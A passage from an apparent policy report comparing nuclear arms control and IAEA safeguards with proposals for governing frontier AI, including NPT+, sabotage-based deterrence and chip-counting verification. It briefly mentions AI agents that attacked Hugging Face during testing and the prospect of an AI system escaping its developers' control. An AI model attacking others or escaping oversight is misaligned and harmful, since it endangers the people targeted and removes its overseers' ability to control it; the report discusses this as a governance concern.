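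Diplomats had been trying to ban all nuclear tests since 1958, but they could not agree on inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. That July the negotiators left out underground tests and agreed to ban the rest in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October.

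Leaving underground tests out of the treaty meant that neither side had to admit the other's inspectors, since aircraft and monitoring stations outside a country could detect an explosion in the air. It also meant that both sides gave up little by complying, because they could go on developing weapons through underground tests.

Signatories of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty kept testing underground for decades. About three-quarters of all nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after 1963. The treaty did much more for public health than for disarmament. France and China refused to sign, and France continued testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980.

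### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two superpowers also wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and the United States did not want to be drawn into a local war between new nuclear powers. In August 1967 the superpowers presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970.

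The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a state without the bomb. These are the main promises and what became of them:

| Article | Promise | Record |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states will not give the bomb to anyone or help others make it | Mostly kept, though China helped Pakistan before joining the treaty in 1992 |
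| II | Other members will not make or acquire the bomb | Iraq and Libya broke this in secret but never got a bomb; North Korea did |
| III | Members without the bomb will accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material | Almost all have agreements with the IAEA, but inspectors have missed secret sites |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and will share equipment and knowledge | About 30 countries have nuclear power; some of the technology can also serve a weapons programme |
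| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Arsenals grew until the mid-1980s and then shrank; all five nuclear-weapon states still have the bomb |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if its supreme interests are in danger | North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

The treaty was originally due to run for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it without a time limit.

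India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. India objected that it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. All three built the bomb, though Israel has never confirmed it. Including North Korea and the five nuclear-weapon states, nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Vermeer's count of ten includes South Africa, which dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991.

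Far fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were probably seven.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had warned. He was arguing for a test ban and had a reason to choose alarming numbers. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop their weapons programmes. Bombs were also expensive, and the material for them was hard to make. But the treaty probably made restraint easier, because a government that gave up the bomb had some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same.

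### No limit on the largest arsenals

Neither treaty limited how many weapons the nuclear powers could have. The world had about 38,000 warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. Separate agreements between Washington and Moscow later brought the number down.

The last of these was New START, which took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them, and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

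This weakened the nuclear powers' side of the 1968 bargain less than three months before the treaty's 2026 review conference was due to open in New York, where the other members could challenge them about it. These conferences take place about every five years, and the previous two, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document. Countries without the bomb have complained for decades that they kept their promise while the nuclear powers neglected disarmament.

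An arms treaty can lapse even after working well for years. New START depended on two governments still wanting it, and no court or police force could make them keep it.

### Does agreement need mutual vulnerability?

In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compare the failed 1946 plan for nuclear control with the successful Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. As Hatz summarises their argument, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from spreading. They conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that makes one country's lead permanent. They also think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance in AI would be.

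The history supports this explanation of why the Soviet Union refused in 1946 and signed in the 1960s, but it does not show that agreements can never preserve a lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly favoured five countries, and most of the others still joined. They got access to nuclear technology, some protection from nuclear-armed neighbours and a promise of disarmament, and many had no realistic prospect of a bomb anyway. The Soviet Union would not accept being defenceless against a rival, but it signed the test ban even though the United States kept a large lead in warheads.

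An American proposal to stop all AI progress at today's level would therefore probably look to China much as Baruch's plan looked to Stalin. Countries with no hope of building frontier AI might accept more restrictions in exchange for something valuable.

Waiting for mutual vulnerability is risky because it may never come. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would similarly stop being useful. AI Frontiers also objects to the nuclear comparison because a country either has the bomb or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, points out that countries may have no comparable reason for restraint in a race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly. Several contributors to Perry World House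 and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also consider traditional arms control poorly suited to AI that matches humans across most tasks.

More hopefully, if a very capable AI system could escape its developers' control, it would endanger the leading country as well as its rivals, even if that country was far ahead. But governments would have to believe this before such an accident happened. That may be hard, since Stalin still preferred to build an atomic bomb after Hiroshima had shown everyone what one could do.

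The Soviet record suggests that the danger of cheating depends on the type of agreement. The Soviet Union joined a 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air, where other countries would have caught it. Some people think no agreement with China would be worth having. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on nuclear and defence policy, argues that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. It says American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese ones did not. The risk of such cheating is a good reason to reject a promise that nobody can check, but not to reject every agreement.

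### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes a model called "NPT+", which builds on what worked in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states that have advanced AI would stop it from spreading to others and agree on rules for how anyone may use it. Countries that chose not to develop it would share in its benefits, as with nuclear power.

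Their argument is mostly historical. They find that this is the only arrangement between many states with a strong record of controlling a powerful military technology. They find no clear case of major powers agreeing not to develop such a technology when it had no substitute. The test ban fits this pattern because countries that gave up testing in the air could still test underground.

NPT+ also has some practical basis. Training a frontier model requires advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. A group of countries that controlled these supplies could withhold them from others, much as nuclear suppliers refuse to sell certain equipment.

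Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear comparison has weaknesses. Specialists handle enriched uranium, but billions of people use AI on ordinary devices, and algorithms and data are easy to copy or steal. AI Frontiers adds that companies have a reason to spread their models widely because they want many customers. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run as many copies as their computers allow, while someone who steals a bomb has only one.

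NPT+ also does little to reduce the largest risk. It could make it harder for a terrorist group or a small dictatorship to get a dangerous model, but it would not stop the leading countries from building a system they could not control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same gap because it did not limit the superpowers' arsenals. The gap matters more with AI because an accident could happen during development, before a government decided to use the system.

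Countries outside the group might also see NPT+ as a way to keep them dependent. India's refusal to sign the NPT in 1968 suggests that countries capable of catching up are the most likely to object.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider close international monitoring of AI development and a single international body that would control the most advanced AI, an idea they take from the 1940s. That body would need less intrusive monitoring, but countries would have to give up more sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say which approach is most feasible.

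### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme described by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. If a country tried to gain dominance, its rivals might corrupt its training run through a cyberattack or, if that failed, bomb the data centre.

This avoids some of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan, because nobody has to give anything up first or trust a rival's word. Sabotage has also partly worked before. Around 2010 a computer program called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium, which delayed Iran's programme but didn't end it.

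A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Copies of a model can also survive the loss of one data centre.

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and some American generals and newspaper columnists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot suggested threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The government never tried this. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the public was tired of war, an attack would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of Europe, and officials did not know how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb.

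A government considering an attack on a rival's AI project would face similar difficulties. It would risk a war, and it would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas sabotage has to come before the feared event, based on intelligence that could be wrong. A false alarm could start the conflict that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

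### The Paris Call

Governments have made several offers of cooperation on AI in 2026, but none is a treaty. On 9 November a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. An earlier list in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* had six governments and ten companies. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

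The signatories promise to develop a common way to evaluate frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and improve how they warn each other about serious incidents. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use is sensible, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

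The declaration is not legally binding. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration does not specify who decides when that is. It sets no deadlines, penalties or level of risk at which a company must stop. The French safety group CeSIA has objected that it lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

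The missing signatures are a more serious weakness of the Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The test ban began with only three countries, but they included the two with by far the largest arsenals. Two leading AI companies signed the Paris Call, but neither of the governments that could enforce a rule on most of the others did.

### The Manchester Compact and the UN's one-year target

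The British proposal could bring in the missing governments. In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. Britain wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on Burnham's four principles of human control, openness, independent checks and AI for good. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Britain is also offering other countries the institute's help testing frontier models.

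Nobody has joined the compact so far, because it has no agreed text. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not legally bind its members, so even a successful summit would produce a political promise. The four principles also leave out the hardest question, which is whether a country would have to slow down or stop work on a system that failed the checks. If the compact does not settle that question, the United States and China may find it easy to sign, but it will do less to restrain them.

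The broadest proposal comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, he told the Security Council that the companies building AI must be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

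Guterres's call went to every member of the United Nations but binds none of them. He has not said who would provide the oversight, whether the framework would be a treaty, or what would happen to a country that ignored it. A year is also very short compared with the time the nuclear treaties took. The test ban took about five years of talks, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took a little over two and a half years from the superpowers' identical drafts in August 1967 to its entry into force.

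Participants at the Barbados summit did discuss what poorer countries would get in return. They proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country access to a basic amount of computing power. This resembles the promise of peaceful nuclear technology that helped persuade states to give up the bomb. It could help win broad support for an AI agreement, though the supply would depend on the countries and companies that have the chips.

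Given how the test ban came about, the United States and China might do better to begin with a narrow agreement that requires neither to give up much. Guterres told the Security Council that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, said the same about their own countries. That was a useful start, but neither government can easily check what software the other has put in its command centres, whereas in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's explosions from abroad.

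## Can AI promises be checked the way nuclear ones are?

A nuclear explosion in the air is easy to detect from another country, but a government can make the material for a bomb in secret. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without the bomb therefore accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections for nuclear material. Several researchers have proposed tracking AI chips in much the same way. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but finding out what their owners do with them is much harder, and counting chips would not reveal that somebody had copied a model.

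### From declaration to report

The IAEA's own guide to safeguards describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and sends the IAEA the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that arrives, leaves and stays, and the government reports the figures to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and install cameras and detectors that keep watch between visits.
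4. On each visit, inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports and check that the material is really there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna. They also wipe dust off surfaces, because traces in it can reveal work that nobody declared.
5. Every year the IAEA's staff draw a conclusion about each country and report it to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.

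If the IAEA's Board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA cannot punish countries itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

In 2023 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 190 countries and covered 1,367 sites, using about 26,000 seals and 1,376 cameras. It carried out 3,136 field checks on a budget of about €190 million. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA reached a conclusion about 175 of the 190 countries in 2024. The other 15 had an outdated form of agreement, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that gives inspectors too little information to reach a conclusion.

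### Eight kilograms in a month

Inspectors need to know how much material must go missing before it matters. The IAEA measures this in significant quantities. Its glossary defines one as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which is more than the Nagasaki bomb's 6 kg or so because it allows for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for a bomb.

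They also need to know how quickly they must notice missing material. Timely detection means discovering the loss before anyone could turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that making the metal parts of a bomb takes seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months from plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. The goal for separated plutonium is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, which could be too late if the plutonium was already metal. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA adopted its detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

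To look for losses, inspectors draw up a balance, usually once a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but inspectors find 592 kg. The missing 8 kg is enough for a bomb. But nobody can measure plutonium perfectly, especially when it is dissolved in acid or stuck inside a pipe. If the plant's measurements of the 8,000 kg it handled are uncertain by 1 per cent, the balance is uncertain by 80 kg, ten times the missing amount. The shortfall could easily be a measurement error, and a theft could go undetected even if no plutonium appeared to be missing.

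If we treat the 80 kg as a standard deviation, the typical size of an error, and inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they have to ignore any gap smaller than about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A country that took 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. It would have to take about 263 kg (3.29 × 80), more than 30 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 95 per cent. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports a similar calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. Miller calculated 246 kg for a large Japanese plant at Rokkasho, which separates plutonium from used fuel.

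More frequent balances help inspectors detect smaller losses. If the plant in the example took stock every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg and be uncertain by less than 7 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself. Inspectors could then reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. But stopping a plant every month to empty and measure it is expensive, and an instrument that always reads slightly high would skew every balance.

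Large gaps do occur in plutonium accounts. By 1994 a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Much of it was probably powder stuck to the equipment, but the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The company spent about $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and took more than two years to bring the missing amount below 10 kg. At Thorp, a British plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium into a sealed room. Lyman says the accounts gave the first sign of a problem in 2005, but the pipe had been leaking for eight months by then.

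Seals and cameras help because they save inspectors from measuring the same material again. Suppose half of the plant's opening stock, 250 kg, sits in sealed containers all year. If the seals are intact, inspectors enter the same figure in the opening and closing stock, so any error in it cancels out. Seals show whether a container has been opened, though they can't prevent it. Cameras can reveal other kinds of cheating, such as borrowing plutonium from another plant for the day of the inspection. Nuclear Engineering International describes seals and cameras as a complement to accounting, which remains the basic check. These tools are least useful for plutonium moving through the plant, where most of the uncertainty arises.

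### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, nuclear inspectors mostly checked the material that countries had declared. In Iraq, that material was largely where it should have been. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it hidden within the declared nuclear programme. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

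North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors noticed the problem 14 years before it tested a bomb, but nobody found a way to make it give up its nuclear programme. In 1992 it declared a small amount of plutonium and said it had separated it in a single operation, but laboratory analysis suggested that there had been several. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites in 1993, and North Korea refused. It agreed to freeze its programme in 1994, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

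The IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The IAEA lists North Korea among the cases that showed it had to look for undeclared nuclear material as well as declared material. A country that accepts the protocol must provide information about its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and about relevant research and manufacturing. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples elsewhere. The protocol is voluntary, and 142 countries had it in force by June 2024. It must be in force for the IAEA to conclude that *all* of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without it, the IAEA can normally conclude this only about the declared material.

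Baker found no known major failure of safeguards in countries with the Additional Protocol. This record is encouraging, but it rests on few known attempts to cheat, and a successful secret programme would not appear in it. Lyman reports that the IAEA's own director of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that every hidden site would be found.

### Iran since 2002

Iran shows what can happen when inspectors know about a programme but lose access to it. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. After years of sanctions and talks, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and accept much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran was still complying when the United States left the deal in 2018, but complied less as American sanctions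 tightened.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from 13 November 2026 in which the agency says it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

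Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. The only place they have visited since the war is the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. By the IAEA's last count, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. That would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but have not been able to for about 17 months.

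Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It has also asked for assurances that inspectors will keep what they learn confidential. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a Board meeting on 19 November. Both explanations could be true. A country would keep inspectors out if it had something to hide, but it might also do so if it expected their reports to help an enemy plan the next bombing raid.

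This matters for AI because some people want to rely on threats to sabotage a rival's data centres. A government that took those threats seriously would have a good reason not to disclose where its data centres were.

### Counting chips

Baker's 2023 study was an early attempt to work out in detail how nuclear verification might apply to AI. Baker examines agreements on training models with thousands of specialised chips, and concludes that, if governments prepare, verifying such agreements could become about as difficult as nuclear verification was. Governments would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and a limited inspection system they could expand later.

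An inspectorate could follow the same steps as the IAEA. Manufacturers would report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip. Owners would declare where they kept their chips and report any sale or disposal. Inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips in the racks with the register. The chips a country had at the start of the year, plus those it made or imported, minus those it exported or destroyed, should equal the chips it has at the end.

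Accounting for chips should be more precise than accounting for plutonium, because chips are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly, much as they now count fuel rods. Nobody could hide a thousand missing chips within a 1 per cent measurement error, but somebody could still falsify the serial numbers or never declare the chips.

| | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Gives off radiation and leaves traces in dust | No distinctive traces; large data centres use a lot of power and need visible cooling equipment, but a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building |
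| Makers | Fewer than ten countries separate it today | A few companies design and make most of them, mainly Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC; China also makes its own |
| Stock in existence | Mostly in used fuel, with the civilian part largely under safeguards or national accounts | Millions of chips already sold, with no complete register |
| Civilian use | Fuel for some reactors | Nearly all of them, in businesses of every kind |

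The best argument for tracking AI chips is that a few factories make nearly all of them and could register new ones. The biggest practical problem is the chips that already exist. Inspectors would have to trace these through years of sales, and smugglers have moved some of them to avoid American export controls. But the unregistered chips would gradually matter less, because AI chips become obsolete within years, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

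*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares ways to locate exported chips. Inspecting a data centre in person is an established method, but it is intrusive. A video inspection intrudes mainly when inspectors set it up. In the least intrusive method, which is new, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel more than 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two-thousandths of a second must be within 300 km of the server. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. The chip would also need a secret key to prove that the reply came from it and not from another machine nearby.

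These methods would miss some computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether large numbers of consumer graphics chips, the kind people buy for games, could be used to break an agreement. If they could, inspectors would have to track a vast number of ordinary computers or accept a gap in their monitoring.

### What are the chips doing?

A full data centre looks much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to check that owners truthfully describe how they use their chips, and that they have no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

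To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the company to save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data it used. They would then repeat a small part of the training on computers that both sides trusted and see whether they got the same result. They could also use power meters to estimate how much work all the chips at the site had done, and subtract the work the company had declared. This subtraction is another material balance, with arithmetic operations instead of kilograms, and it has the same problem of measurement error.

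Suppose an agreement prohibits training any model with more than 10^26 operations without permission. A data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. In a year the site performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If inspectors can estimate that total only to within 10 per cent, they could miss 1.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for a prohibited training run. With an error of 1 per cent, they could miss about an eighth of the limit.

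Inspectors would also need to detect the prohibited run within about a month, as they do with plutonium, because that data centre could complete it in 29 days if it did nothing else. Annual visits would be far too infrequent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as possible today, but says they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Data centres would therefore need some form of monitoring between visits, like the seals and cameras in a nuclear plant.

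Baker and colleagues propose six methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Each could in principle verify an agreement alone, and using several would make cheating harder. But the technical methods will probably be possible to evade until researchers develop and test them much further. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to whoever ordered it.

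Two studies from 2024 support physical inspections as a practical starting point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspecting data centres can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. Wasil and colleagues reviewed verification methods the same year and thought inspections needed some more research but no fundamental breakthrough, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The most demanding inspections are not yet feasible. They would combine surprise visits, constant monitoring and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

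These proposals seem good enough for an agreement whose members mostly want to reassure each other, but they would not yet catch a government that was determined to cheat and had prepared for it.

### Limits that have to keep falling

Any agreement of this kind needs a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rules apply. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, uses 10^26 operations. The IAEA's 8 kg figure depends on the physics of plutonium and has stayed the same for decades, but the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model falls as researchers find more efficient methods.

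If efficiency improves k-fold each year, then after t years a developer will be able to use 10^26 operations to get a model as capable as one that needs k^t × 10^26 today. To keep a ceiling of 10^26 operations equally strict, a government would have to lower it to 10^26 ÷ k^t over that time.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes k, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, about 2.8. The paper's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months puts k between 1.8 and 5.3. The value of k may be higher now that AI systems help with the research.

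At the central estimate, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would allow, after one year, a model that now takes 2.8 × 10^26 and, after three years, one that now takes about 23 × 10^26. Lowering the ceiling to compensate would make violations harder to find. With the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Three years later, an equally capable model could be trained in 90 days on about 1,400 of the same chips, or on fewer if chips had also become faster. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so this run would be at or beyond the limit of what those methods could catch.

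How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If governments only want to watch the most capable models at any given time, a fixed threshold may work for years, because leading companies keep using more compute. If they want to prevent anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall every year and eventually becomes too low for inspectors to enforce. Baker recognised in 2023 that thresholds would need updating, and also suggested stopping training once a model's hacking ability reached a set level, regardless of the compute used. That rule would hold up better as training became more efficient, but inspectors would need access to the model itself.

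### Nothing goes missing when someone copies a model

A material balance can detect missing plutonium because a plant that loses 8 kg has 8 kg less. It would not detect the loss of a copy of a model's weights, since the company would still have the model and all its chips.

A thief also needs very little equipment to use the copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A single server with eight recent AI chips has enough memory to run it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident that nobody was using one for prohibited research only if they monitored virtually every relevant group of chips in the world.

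The usual reply is that running a model at large scale does take many chips. If one eight-chip server can run 100 copies at once, a government that wanted a million AI workers would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. Counting chips could therefore help stop a country from secretly automating its economy or its weapons research with a stolen model.

The reply is much weaker for harm that needs only a few copies. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. On the same assumption, they could have run on seven servers, which would fit in a small office. Companies also publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, and no inspectorate could recall those weights. Because chip counts cannot prevent the misuse of stolen or published weights, protection has to come from security at the companies and tests before release.

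### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

Supporters of these proposals can point out that nuclear verification once looked just as intrusive. Nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. The strongest systems also began as weaker ones. The IAEA's first inspectors visited research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear safeguards countries already accept, or less.

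An inspectorate could also make caution less risky. A government might slow down its own companies if it could see that its rivals were not secretly speeding up work in their data centres. Intelligence agencies can provide some of this information, but a government has no reason to believe what a rival's spies say about their own country.

Critics doubt that there is anything suitable to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, whereas no method can reliably find harmful behaviour in AI before it happens. Examining a model's internal workings does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is a strong objection to an agency that would certify models as safe, but a weaker one to an agency that would count chips and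 check how much computing a company had done.

Hatz lists further objections from critics, including that AI is hard to detect, that its development is fast and unpredictable, and that experts disagree about the risks. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. The United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the treaty against biological weapons partly because inspectors might have learned companies' secrets, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

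The IAEA is also the wrong model in one important respect, because it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and their weapons are not inspected. An exact copy for AI would inspect almost every country except the United States and China, where most frontier AI is.

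The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for the United States and China. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, each side could station inspectors around the clock at some of the other's missile factories to check every vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at the gates of a chip factory or a large data centre could do something similar without seeing any company's code. But each superpower accepted inspections only because it got the same access in return. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States and might worry that an exact count would reveal a weakness.

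The IAEA's early years suggest a smaller first step. In the 1960s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards applied mostly to nuclear material and equipment that one country had supplied to another. Governments could start with AI chips sold abroad, since the seller can make inspection a condition of the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that inspecting these exports would also test methods for later international agreements. Such inspections would not cover chips that American companies keep at home or that China makes for itself, so the two leading countries would still have to agree to inspect each other.

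## What rules followed nuclear crises and accidents, and how soon?

Nuclear safeguards developed over decades, but governments and companies agreed on some other nuclear rules within months of a crisis or an accident. These cases matter for AI because many people expect that a serious accident would finally bring binding rules.

| Event | Gap it exposed | What followed | Months between | What it could enforce |
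|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Leaders needed hours to exchange messages | Moscow-Washington hotline, June 1963 | 8 | Nothing |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Reactor operators did not learn from each other's near misses | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, December 1979 | 9 | No legal powers, but poor ratings could raise a member's insurance costs |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | A government could stay silent while radiation spread abroad | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | 5 | A legal duty to warn, without penalties |
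| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Some countries had unsafe reactors and weak regulators | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 98 | A legal duty to report to other members, without penalties |

### The hotline

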